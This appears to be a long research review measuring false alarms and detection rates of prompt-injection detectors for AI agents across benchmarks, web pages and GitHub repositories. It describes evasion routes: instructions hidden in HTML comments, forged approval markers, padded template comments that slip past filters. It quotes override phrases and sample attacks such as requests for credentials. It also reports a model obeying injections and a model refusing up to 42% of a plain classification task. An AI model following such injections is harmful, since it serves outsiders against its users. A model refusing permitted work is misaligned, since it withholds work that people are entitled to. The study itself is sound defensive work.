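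Sheltron, a small 2026 detector, gets the format from markers at the start of its input instead of inferring it from the text. The markers indicate who wrote the text, whether to trust it and what kind of source it came from. On AgentDojo, Sheltron's FPR was 28.6% when Liu labelled tool outputs "other" and 10.6% when Liu labelled them "tool result", with the same model and data. On τ-bench, the same change of label lowered the FPR from 85.6% to 4.4%. An operator who overlooks this setting gets a detector that is close to unusable.

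The same mismatch arises when a detector screens an agent's planned actions. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a security system for agents, reports a test on 50 legitimate actions. A DeBERTa classifier labelled 14 of them injections with a confidence of 1.00, including file writes, file deletions and web requests. The developers attribute these errors to the classifier's training on injection text, which does not look like the contents of an action. Their default configuration, which skips the classifier for such actions and has a language model check them in context, blocked none of the 50.

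Stripping markup takes an operator almost no effort, but if only the detector's copy is stripped, an attacker can hide an instruction in an HTML comment that the detector never receives and the agent reads in full. Giving both the same cleaned text is safer, though it may remove a link or table that the agent needs.

### Why a stricter threshold does not save a weak detector

PIGuard catches 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks in Liu's main test at the default threshold, but only 2.1% at the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. As with PromptGuard, some harmless texts score close to the maximum, so a threshold high enough to let them through also lets through nearly all of the attacks. Removing the field names does little about this. PIGuard then catches 3.0% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and ProtectAI v2 catches 13.2%.

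These detection rates depend on very few harmless outputs. Each time Liu planted an attack template in AgentDojo, 144 of the 339 outputs changed and 195 stayed the same. The main test uses three templates, so its 585 harmless outputs are the same 195 counted three times, and an FPR of 1% amounts to about two distinct outputs. One or two unusual outputs can therefore move the threshold far. For one of the language models that Liu prompted as a judge, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 27% to 75%.

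The 195 outputs are also the easier ones. PIGuard flagged about 100 of the full 339 when they were clean but only 39 of the 195, so it flagged about 61 of the other 144, or 42%. For ProtectAI v2 the figure is 44%. Those 144 outputs can contain other people's text, such as emails and calendar entries. The detection test does not count them among its harmless outputs because each one carries an attack there. A threshold that allows 1% false alarms on the remaining outputs would probably produce more than 1% in use, so the already low detection rates for PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 may be overstated.

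Liu used only fixed attacks from public benchmarks. Attacks adapted to each detector would lower every detection rate, but the false-alarm figures would stay the same.

### What the detectors had seen in training

PIGuard catches 95.1% of attacks at 1% FPR on the BIPIA test set, more than any other detector in the study, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Detection on BIPIA does not predict detection on AgentDojo (the rank correlation is 0.01). The correlation between AgentDojo and τ-bench is only 0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance with fifteen detectors. Prismor drops from 72.2% on AgentDojo to 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron climbs from 20.1% to 95.2%.

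Liu traced PIGuard's BIPIA score to its training data, which Li and Liu had published. The data include 1,116 BIPIA inputs, among them 31% of the clean emails and most of the text attacks in BIPIA's training half. They include none of the attacks in the test half, so the score does not come simply from memorising those attacks. But both halves come from the same generator, with attacks in the same kinds of email and table, so PIGuard had trained on inputs in the same format as the test.

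A comparison within τ-bench separates the effect of the format from that of the attack text. PIGuard's training data also contain 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu placed all 62 inside τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs whose attack was in its training data and 55.8% of those whose attack was not. Training on an attack did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Only nine attacks, in perhaps 85 outputs, were absent from the training data, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit but not a large one.

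Horizon-Labs's results support the same conclusion. It leads on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu searched the five agent-related datasets in its training mix and found no attack from any of the test benchmarks. Its developers did train it on the same kind of input as the agent benchmarks use, with instructions planted in documents and tool responses.

Liu's conclusion that a detector works on inputs resembling its training inputs does not fully explain the table. Only two of the fifteen detectors have training data open enough to audit. Prompt Guard 2 has almost no false alarms, although its documentation mentions no training on agent data. Sheltron's documentation does mention such training, but the detector still flags 10.6% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Agent-style training data seem to help, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a low false-alarm rate. The audits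 also find only verbatim copies in the detectors' fine-tuning data. According to *Gate AI*, public sets such as BIPIA almost certainly also appear in the pretraining data of the underlying models, which nobody can check.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found the same inflation by a different method, training classifiers on the internal states of language models using 18 datasets. The classifiers' AUROC was 8.4 percentage points higher on held-back items from the datasets they were trained on than on a dataset they had never seen. After Fomin merged two of the datasets, six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text. A classifier can therefore often get the label right by recognising which dataset a text came from, which may explain part of the gap.

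Shire and Kim tested whether better training examples close the gap. One of their detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on held-back data but flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they took from public collections. Adding hard negatives to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in a similar style, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. When they separated the possible causes, they found that surface structure resembling an injection's had the largest effect and that the source of the text had a smaller, separate effect.

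Mozilla.ai's comparison of detectors, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025), shows how the problem can mislead a buyer. It recommends PIGuard as a strong guard against indirect injection that also lets harmless prompts through. The attacks were BIPIA emails and tables, but the harmless examples were chat prompts from another dataset, so the comparison didn't test whether detectors could tell a clean email from an injected one. The published precision and recall imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Its precision was still 79% on emails and 88% on tables because at least half of the test items were attacks.

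### Telling a detector what the user asked for

A password confirmation looks less suspicious to someone who knows that the user asked for a new password. Liu tested in two ways whether this information helps.

The first was to use two general models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as prompted judges that are given the request. The prompt told them to answer "No" when the data merely describe a procedure, which is an important exception for software documentation. On τ-bench, the judges flagged 4.4% and 5.4% of harmless outputs and would have blocked 9.0% and 9.6% of tasks. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks. Llama's training data end six months before AgentDojo's release, so it cannot have memorised the answers. These results are respectable for models without special training, but Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender raise fewer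 false alarms and catch more attacks with a small fraction of the computation.

Liu's other test used Sheltron, the one detector with an input for the request. With the request added, Sheltron flagged 26.0% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs instead of 10.6%, and 69.7% of τ-bench's instead of 4.4%. On AgentDojo, its AUROC improved from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection at 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would choose, so it can rise while a detector gets worse at the thresholds they would use.

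Sheltron's developers do not document this use, and Liu suspects that the model never learned what to do with a request. Work on a detector trained for the purpose supports that reading. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, a separate group from the Liu of the replay study, argue that nobody can tell a malicious instruction from a harmless one without the user's request and the surrounding text. Their detector judges one sentence at a time. It uses an embedding φ, a function that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and describes sentence *s* in an output *d*, fetched for a request *q*, by joining two such lists:

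φ(s) and φ(q + d) − φ(q + d without s)

The first represents the sentence alone, and the second represents how much the sentence changes the combined meaning of the request and the output. A small classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations indicate an attack. The system deletes only the sentences the classifier flags, so a false alarm removes a sentence rather than the whole page.

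In live-agent tests on AgentDojo and a harder successor, they report that this detector beat existing defences on task completion, attack success rate or both. But they generated its training data from examples in three of AgentDojo's four suites, so part of the gain on AgentDojo may again come from familiar formats. The successor is the fairer test because its tools and tasks were new to the detector. Taken with Sheltron's failure, the result suggests that the user's request helps detectors that have learned to use it and can confuse others.

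### From one output to a whole session

The step from flagged outputs to blocked tasks follows from a short calculation. If a detector flags a harmless output with probability *f*, it passes that output with probability 1 − *f*. If the outputs are independent, it passes all *n* outputs in a task with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In Liu's data, AgentDojo has 339 tool outputs over 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task, and τ-bench has 1,533 over 675, or about 2.3 per task. The table compares the formula's prediction with the share of tasks that Liu found were blocked.

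| Detector and benchmark | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| PromptGuard, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 91.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard, τ-bench | 11.0% | 23.3% | 20.9% |

The predictions are all too high, partly because tasks differ in length (AgentDojo's longest needs 18 calls) and using the average length overstates the share of tasks with an alarm. False alarms also cluster within tasks, which explains why the three detectors differ on AgentDojo even though they screened the same tasks and flagged almost the same share of outputs. PromptGuard's roughly 108 false alarms fell in 52 tasks, while ProtectAI v2's 102 fell in 67. Outputs within a task often come from the same tool in the same format, so a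 detector that flags one by mistake is likely to flag the next.

Coding sessions are much longer than these tasks. Suppose an agent reads 50 tool outputs while fixing a bug. At an FPR of 1%, the formula gives a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, and at 0.1% it gives 5%. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of τ-bench's outputs, which blocked 1.6% of those short tasks. At the same rate, it would interrupt about 30% of 50-output sessions.

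Clustering would probably lower these figures, since a coding agent may run the same tests a dozen times and get nearly the same log each time. Sessions with a false alarm would then get it repeatedly, and retrying the step would not help.

How far the rates themselves apply to coding agents is unknown. Both benchmarks return tidy records from invented databases, and neither includes a coding suite, so no detector in the replay had to screen a build log, a source file or a list of code changes. The READMEs are the closest to what a coding agent reads, and changing only their format changed PIGuard's FPR by a factor of four.

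Liu advises measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs. A team can record sessions it knows are free of attacks and run the detector on them. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 harmless outputs with no flags, such as 60 sessions of 50 outputs each, and more if many outputs are near-copies of each other.

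## Web pages screened before an agent reads them: BrowseSafe++

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser agent, has far more recorded tool outputs than most teams could collect. It worked with researchers at Purdue and Rutgers to build BrowseSafe++, a set of 38,675 pairs of web pages, using pages that a deployed browser agent had read. One page in each pair contains an injection. The other, the control, is the same page without the injection, so any flag on a control is a false alarm.

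Chen and colleagues took the injections in 32,187 pairs from live websites and those in the other 6,488 from *BrowseSafe*, the 2025 predecessor. All 14,719 pages in *BrowseSafe* contain harmless "distractors" that resemble attacks, so suspicious surface features don't reliably indicate a page's label. But its attacked and clean pages were not matched, so they could still differ in topic or layout.

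Each page in BrowseSafe++ comes as HTML source, Markdown (plain text with light formatting), a screenshot and an accessibility tree (the outline of text and controls that browsers build for screen readers). An agent whose fetch tool converts pages to text, like the one in the migration-guide example, reads something close to the Markdown.

### How many flagged pages contained an injection

Chen and colleagues started with every page that the browser agent's own classifier had flagged between September 2025 and September 2026. They added up to 3,000 pages a day that matched keyword patterns, and removed duplicates. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then judged each page twice. The team kept a page if at least four of the six verdicts were that it contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent away from its task.

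To protect privacy, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, replaced names, brands and prose on the surviving pages with invented equivalents and left the injections unchanged. Further checks removed pages that still contained private details or had lost the injection in one of the four forms.

| Stage | Production pages left |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the agent's classifier | about 603,000 |
| With keyword-matched pages added | 1,152,315 |
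| After removing duplicates | 1,092,957 |
| Confirmed by the model votes | 58,036 |
| After rewriting | 48,092 |
| After checking all four forms | 33,561 |
| After final review | 32,187 |

If every confirmed page came from the classifier and none from the keyword patterns, the judges upheld 9.6% of the classifier's 603,000 flags. Those flags include duplicates, but subtracting all 59,358 duplicates would raise the share only to 10.7%. At least 89% of the classifier's flags were therefore false alarms by the judges' standard.

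The judges are language models and may have rejected some real injections. But they accepted all 7,297 attacks from the earlier BrowseSafe set, so they seem to recognise plain attacks reliably. Perplexity may also have tuned the classifier to over-flag, which would be sensible if a flag only triggers a closer check. These numbers don't give a false-positive rate, because that depends on how many pages the agent read in total. If it had read a billion pages (an invented figure), 545,000 false alarms would be a rate of about 0.05%.

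Khodayari and colleagues' search of the open web also produced many harmless matches, which they checked largely by hand. They report about 15,300 injections from an analysis of 1.2 billion web addresses, but only 12,075 came from those addresses, which are in Common Crawl. The other 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, services that scan internet-connected machines.

For each match, the researchers recorded the phrase, 1,000 characters of context and its position in the page, then grouped matches that were alike in all three. They inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what harmless matches looked like, and gave the same labels to matches with the same surrounding tags, address parameters and page topic. They opened representative pages in a browser for many of the remaining matches, and reviewed those still unresolved one by one. Two reviewers divided the work, and the team cross-checked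 200 entries from each.

The researchers accepted every match in HTTP headers as an injection without reviewing it, because the phrases have no normal use there. Headers are the technical fields that a server sends before the page. They account for 5,408 of the 12,075 Common Crawl injections. Outside the headers, the reviewers confirmed 6,667 of 22,452 matches, or 30%. Including headers raises the share to 43%. The 30% figure is more relevant to a coding agent, since its fetch tool will normally discard the headers.

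### False alarms on the controls

Chen and colleagues rank detectors by their F1 scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

BrowseSafe++ reports F1 scores multiplied by 100. Half of its test pages contain an attack, so a detector that flags every page has a precision of 50%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. A score in the seventies is therefore poor. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.9 on HTML while flagging 67% of the clean pages.

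Detection rate is easy to confuse with balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on attacked and clean pages. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports Perplexity's figure of a 91% detection rate for its 2025 detector, but the results in the company's *BrowseSafe-Bench* put the detection rate at 84.1%. The 91% matches the detector's balanced accuracy.

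The next table compares four prompted frontier models with BrowseSafe-Guard, a 0.8-billion-parameter detector that Chen and colleagues trained on 29,500 of their pairs. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates.

| Detector | F1, HTML | Attacks detected, HTML | FPR, HTML | FPR, Markdown | FPR, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 98% | 1.4% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
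| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 97% | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 98% | 21.0% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 | 99% | 25.3% | 21.0% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | about 80% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |

On HTML, Sonnet 5 catches slightly more attacks than BrowseSafe-Guard but flags a quarter of the clean pages. Opus 5.5 raises few false alarms but misses one attack in five. BrowseSafe-Guard's lead is much smaller on Markdown, where its F1 is 93.3 and GPT-6 Astra's is 91.3.

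BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented graphics processor, while the frontier models cost between $18.95 and $180.61, roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much. BrowseSafe-Guard also returns a score, so an operator can raise its threshold. At a stricter threshold, its FPR on Markdown falls from 7.4% to 0.9% and its detection rate falls from about 94% to 84%. Many of the detectors in Liu's replay lost nearly all their detections at a similar FPR. Chen and colleagues chose both thresholds on pairs outside the test set, as an operator would have to.

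The prompted models' false-positive rates may partly reflect how the researchers made the pages. The detection prompt warns against fake web domains and gives an address at a made-up, hyphenated domain as its example of an attack. But the rewriting replaced real web addresses with invented ones, many apparently ending in "-example". A model that follows the prompt closely might flag a clean page because of these addresses alone, while BrowseSafe-Guard could learn from its training pairs that such addresses are harmless.

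The wording of the prompt also affects the number of false alarms. During construction, a check apparently run by Sonnet 5 passed every control as benign. When Sonnet 5 received the detection prompt instead, it flagged 21% to 28% of them.

Checking every form of a page would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, detects 73.7% of attacks using the single text form it does best on, and 87.7% if a flag on any of the three text forms counts. It also flags 35% of clean accessibility trees, so the combined false positive rate would be at least 35%.

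### Training on a page and its clean copy

If a developer collects pages with injections from forums and clean pages from news sites, a detector trained on them can learn to flag forums instead of injections. In BrowseSafe++, every forum page with an injection has a clean copy on the same topic, in the same style and with the same buttons and help text, so none of those features predicts whether a page contains an injection.

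The training objective makes direct use of the pairing. For an attacked page x⁺ and its control x⁻, training minimises

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here f is the detector's raw score, which is positive when the detector predicts that an injection is more likely than not. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a clean page. The function softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The last term therefore penalises the detector unless the attacked page scores well above its control. For the text detector, the margin m is 0.5 and the weight λ is 0.75.

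Suppose the migration guide with the line "Ignore the earlier steps" scores 2.5 when clean and 3.0 with an injection added. The detector is right about the injected version, which adds a penalty of only 0.05, and wrong about the clean one, which adds 2.58. Half the sum of these penalties is 1.31. The scores differ by exactly the margin, so the last term is 0.75 × ln 2, or 0.52, and the total is 1.83. If training lowers the clean version's score to −2 and leaves the injected version's at 3, the total falls to about 0.10.

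The suspicious line appears in both versions and adds about the same amount to both scores, so its effect roughly cancels in f(x⁺) − f(x⁻). To produce that gap, the detector has to respond to something that only the attacked version contains.

A detector could learn to identify attacked pages without recognizing malicious intent. The injection is nearly the only prose on an attacked page that Haiku 4.5 did not rewrite, so a detector could learn to spot text that doesn't match its surroundings. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, so it could also learn to spot a change of language. Many harmless pages also mix sources and languages. For example, a Chinese programming tutorial may contain English commands and error messages, and a detector that relied on such mismatches would flag it.

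### When a refusal counts as a flag

Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42.0% of the attacked HTML pages and 18.2% of the clean ones, although the prompt asked only for a classification. The system using the detector then has to decide what to do with each unclassified page.

| How the system treats a refusal | Attacks stopped, HTML | Clean pages flagged, HTML |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the page out of the count | 90% | 6.5% |
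| Treats it as a flag | 94% | 23.6% |
| Lets the page through | 52% | 5.3% |

Chen and colleagues publish the false-positive rates in the first two rows, and the other figures are calculated from their results. When refusals count as flags, Fable's false-positive rate on HTML is 23.6%, made up of the 18.2% of clean pages that it refused and 6.5% of the 81.8% that it answered. The agent loses the page whether the detector calls it an attack or declines to answer. Leaving refusals out makes Fable look like one of the more accurate detectors, but an operator can't leave them out.

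Fable 5.1 is an extreme case. Opus 5.5 gave no valid answer for 4% to 5% of the pages, mainly because it refused, and its results exclude those pages. In Perplexity's earlier results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused 419 of 3,680 test pages without reasoning and 613 with a small reasoning budget. The published scores imply that reasoning lowered its FPR from about 26% to 6%, although some of that drop may come from the additional refusals.

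### Why these are not rates for the ordinary web

Most of the controls are pages that a classifier or keyword pattern picked out and that contained an injection, which the researchers then removed. They are therefore far from a random sample of the web. The remaining text may still be unusual, for instance because it discusses AI agents or contains many commands. A detector would probably flag fewer pages on a typical news site or in a library's documentation.

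The selection also left out some of the hardest harmless pages. The judges rejected 1,034,921 candidates that the classifier had flagged or that matched a keyword pattern. These probably include security articles that quote attacks, documentation for AI tools and other text that detectors often confuse with injections. None of those pages became controls, so the published false-alarm rates could be too low for an agent that often reads about AI software. The rejected pages would have made a useful second test of false alarms.

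BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage because the same process, including the rewriting by Haiku 4.5, produced its training and test pages. The prompted models had no such training. This can matter a great deal. For example, PIGuard did far worse on AgentDojo than on BIPIA. BrowseSafe-Guard may hold up better on unfamiliar pages because its injections come from real websites and its training data are more varied. A test on pages from another source that haven't been rewritten would show whether it does.

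Code repositories make up only 4% of the pairs. The published rates combine all twelve kinds of website, so they cannot show whether a detector raises more false alarms on the pages that coding agents read most.

### What blocking a clean page does to the task

Every pair comes with a user task that depends on the page, so Chen and colleagues could also measure the harm from false alarms. They ran 1,024 of these tasks with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, as the agent. In one condition, BrowseSafe-Guard screened each Markdown page first. If it flagged a page, the system replaced its text with a notice and let the agent continue.

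BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 6.93% of the clean pages, and the share of clean tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. That is about 71 flagged pages and 68 additional failures, so nearly every false alarm made the agent fail a task. The agent has little chance to recover because the answer to each task is on the blocked page. A coding agent that can find the same information elsewhere would fail fewer tasks.

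The protection was modest because the agent seldom obeyed the original injections even without the detector. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages that contained them, but this lowered the attack success rate only from 4.00% to 1.37%. If one page in 100 carried such an injection, the detector would prevent between two and three successful attacks over 10,000 tasks and cause about 657 clean tasks to fail, or roughly 250 failures for each attack prevented.

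The detector causes fewer failed tasks per attack prevented when the attacker is persistent. Chen and colleagues also let a program rewrite each injection after every failed attempt, using the agent's responses as a guide. After eight attempts, the attack had succeeded on 78.9% of tasks without the detector and 60.4% with it. If one page in 100 were attacked, that would mean about 35 failed tasks for each attack prevented. After 64 attempts, the success rates were 93.6% and 84.2%, and the number of failed tasks per attack prevented would rise again, to about 70.

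### A filter between the retriever and the model

A retriever also hands an agent text that it needs for its task, and a filter at that point can remove it. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested such a filter on 847 attacks and 500 harmless contexts. It converts each retrieved passage *p* into an embedding and computes

score(p) = α · d(p, R) − β · d(p, A)

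R is a collection of harmless passages, and A is a collection of known attacks. Each d is the distance from *p* to the nearest item in one of these collections, and α and β are weights. A passage scores high if it resembles a known attack and is unlike any harmless passage in R. The filter also checks for words such as "ignore", "override" and "system prompt" where they do not fit the subject of the query.

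Ramakrishnan and Balaji added two more layers. One puts markers around the retrieved text and warns the model not to follow instructions in it. The other checks the model's response before the user receives it.

| Defence | Harmless contexts flagged | Task performance kept | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 73.2% |
| Filter | 8.2% | 97.1% | 41.0% |
| Filter and marked prompt | 6.4% | 95.8% | 23.4% |
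| All three layers | 5.7% | 94.3% | 8.7% |

Most false alarms came from legitimate text that reads like instructions, such as technical documentation describing system commands, so an agent that works from documentation would probably lose more than the average of 5.7%. That average also depends on the response check, which Ramakrishnan and Balaji say corrects some of the filter's mistakes. It is unclear why rewording the prompt would lower the false positive rate from 8.2% to 6.4%, since the prompt does not change the passage the filter scores.

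The 94.3% does not measure the harm from these false alarms. Ramakrishnan and Balaji tested performance with MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HellaSwag (picking the most likely continuation of a text) and subject-specific questions. An agent in the middle of a build depends on retrieved documentation far more than a model answering exam questions does. Performance also dropped as the FPR fell, so false alarms cannot be the main cause of the loss. Ramakrishnan and Balaji attribute it mostly to longer prompts. The seven models they used, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, are also several generations old.

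Adding the agent's own manuals to R could reduce false alarms on documentation. Suppose both weights are 1, the filter flags scores above −0.10, and a passage from the migration guide lies 0.30 from the nearest harmless passage and 0.35 from the nearest attack. Its score is −0.05, so the filter flags it. If the operator adds an earlier edition of the guide, the distance to the nearest harmless passage might fall to 0.05 and the score to −0.30, and the filter would let the passage through. But an attacker who changes only the package name in the install command would barely move the embedding, so the filter would let the altered passage through too.

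## Instructions that belong in the repository: GitHub text and agent-skill scanners

Much of what a coding agent reads comes from code repositories, but BrowseSafe++ contains few of them. Repositories are hard for detectors to classify because, besides commands and quoted attacks, many now contain instructions addressed to AI agents.

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular GitHub repositories for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, two files that hold a project's instructions to coding agents. At least one was present in 26.3% of the repositories and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. In a sample classified by a language model, 98.2% of the projects with such files gave at least one rule and 77.8% prohibited something. Most of the directives (74%) came without a reason. Of the projects with rules on commit messages, 7.5% forbid crediting an AI,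 which resembles an attacker's request for secrecy. In 44 projects, the text came from the development server of the web framework Next.js, which adds a warning that the framework's interfaces may differ from the model's training data.

An agent usually loads its own project's file as trusted instructions, so a detector may never screen it. But when the agent opens someone else's repository, the same kind of text arrives as ordinary tool output.

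### Phrase matching finds the discussion of attacks

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo looked for real injections in GitHub's issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments. They first tried the method that Khodayari and colleagues had used on the open web, matching 3,721 phrases against one month of text. After removing the output of AI review tools and anything a repository's owner had written, they read all 123 remaining matches.

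| What the match turned out to be | Matches |
|---|---|
| Coincidental English, such as "return exactly" | 53 |
| Vulnerability reports and security discussions that quote attacks | 29 |
| Tests of input sanitisers and injection detectors | 12 |
| Notices against AI, checklists and games | 22 |
| Not a false alarm | 7 |

So 94% of the GitHub matches were false, compared with about 70% on the open web outside HTTP headers. The comparison is rough because the two searches used different phrases and filters, but a higher rate on GitHub is plausible, since people build and debug AI software there and quote attacks as they work. For example, an agent that maintains a sanitiser (a program that strips dangerous input) has to read the attacks the sanitiser should strip.

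### From 142.7 million items to 2,281

Nakibly and Babo then searched for hidden text instead of particular wording. GitHub never displays HTML comments, but an agent that receives the raw text reads them. People who quote an attack to discuss it normally want others to see it, so searching only hidden text should exclude most of those discussions.

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments, August 2025 to September 2026 | 142,716,078 |
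| With hidden text, after removing routine bot markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| After removing text from project templates | 5,251 |
| After manual review | 2,281 |

The fast model received each item's title and hidden text, where the item appeared, and roughly who wrote it. It was prompted to flag anything doubtful. The stronger model also received the repository's name, and its prompt listed common errors, such as mistaking documentation that quotes an injection for a real injection.

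Templates accounted for 60% of what the stronger model kept. Many projects supply a template for new issues and pull requests, with guidance in hidden comments, and GitHub copies it into every one that people open. The guidance then appears to come from whoever opened the issue or pull request.

Manual review removed another 2,970 items. Of these, 1,901 were misread notes or owners' tests of their own systems, 41 were declared security tests or attacks on ordinary automation, and 1,028 were markers that only conventional software reads or for which the reviewers found no reader.

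The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, and the reviewers upheld 32. The other 987 were false alarms, about 7 per million items scanned, which is a far lower false-positive rate than any useful detector achieved in the earlier tests. Precision was still only 3%, because real attacks occurred about once in 3.3 million items. The figure of 7 per million is also too low, since it excludes any false alarms that the template check had already removed. The model missed 11 of the 43 attacks that the reviewers eventually confirmed.

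### Four uses of hidden text

| Use | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-party orchestration | 1,519 (67%) | A project's agent posts a hidden claim on an issue so that its other agents leave the issue alone |
| Content override | 374 (16%) | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Defensive text | 345 (15%) | A template tells agents not to edit the section reserved for a person |
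| Attack | 43 (2%) | An outsider asks a project's agent to reveal its credentials |

Two thirds of the findings came from projects coordinating their own agents. This use is also growing fastest. Among new issues and pull requests, it rose from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million between June and September 2026, while attacks showed no clear trend. Harmless text that a detector might flag is therefore becoming more common relative to attacks. Five projects accounted for 56% of the coordination findings, so a detector's false-alarm rate could vary enormously between repositories.

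The tone of a hidden instruction is a poor guide to whether it is malicious, because harmless and malicious instructions can both claim authority and demand obedience. One project's automation posts a hidden comment telling its AI reviewer to change the title of a pull request. The comment is harmless, though it says that the instruction is mandatory and that no confirmation is needed. In a Microsoft repository, an outsider hid a note to the agent that sorts new issues. The note said that the issue had already passed review and that the agent must approve it.

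### Who wrote it, and whose agent reads it

Nakibly and Babo argue that the same words can be configuration or an attack, depending on who wrote them and whose agent they address. Suppose a hidden comment tells a project's agent to mark an issue as reviewed and skip the remaining checks (an invented example). The comment is a setting if a maintainer wrote it, but an attempt to bypass the checks if a stranger did. A detector that receives only the text must give it the same score in both cases, so it will either flag the maintainer's comment or miss the stranger's.

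The argument applies to some attacks more than others. Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets, and a request to send credentials to an unknown server is suspicious whoever makes it. Eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, which is much harder to recognise without knowing the author. But knowing the author is not always enough. Thirteen of the attacks came from repository owners' accounts, including 11 issues in which one person required any agent that took the job to promote their repositories first. The agents at risk there belonged to other people. The study therefore defines an attack by its victim, and its reviewers needed three kinds of evidence about where a text came from.

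The simplest is the author's role, which GitHub records for each item. In the published counts, accounts with no link to the project wrote the text behind 95 of the findings, and 29 of those (31%) were attacks. Owners, members and collaborators wrote the text behind 1,419, of which 6 (0.4%) were attacks. An outsider cannot fake a role by typing it into a comment. They would have to take over a trusted account or, for the weaker label of "contributor", get a change accepted. However, a trusted account can pass on a stranger's words. One small game has a bot that files players' feature requests as GitHub issues, which the owner's coding agent then implements. One player's request included a secret reward for that player. GitHub records the role of the bot's account on such an issue, so the role can't be used to judge the player.

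Outsiders also can't easily fake template history directly, because a maintainer has to accept any change to a template. Nakibly and Babo compared each hidden comment with every version of the project's templates since August 2025. To allow for small edits, they counted a comment as template text if a whole template comment made up at least half of it. An attacker could copy a 400-character template comment, add up to 400 characters, and still match. The study's count could have missed such an attack, because it excluded items made up entirely of matching text from manual review. A filter that used the same rule would let the attack through. Requiring an exact match would stop this attack, but contributors who edit the guidance while filling in the form could then set off false alarms.

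To identify orchestration, the reviewers also searched each project for the prompt or script that reads a marker. Finding one shows that the project uses that format, but not who wrote a particular marker. The code is often public, so an attacker can read it and copy the format. In 10 projects, 47 markers recorded an approval or a skipped check, and these would be the obvious ones to forge. Such forgery is plausible, but Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a project's real marker, and they did not examine whether the software reading these markers checks who wrote them.

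They recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping hidden text written by the project's members and bots. The one countermeasure they found in use removes every HTML comment before the agent sees the text. It works against these attacks. When they replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one model obeyed 8 of them, and no model obeyed any once the comments were removed. But across the 2,281 findings, the same filter would delete 52 harmless messages for each attack. Each deletion does less harm than losing a page, since the visible text remains. Still, if the filter deletes a request to leave a section for a human, the agent may well fill that section in.

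### Scanners for agent skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Public hubs distribute skills and run scanners on them. The same problem is extreme for these scanners because users install a skill so that an agent will follow its instructions. On the hub ClawHub, NVIDIA's scanner skillspector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it had analysed.

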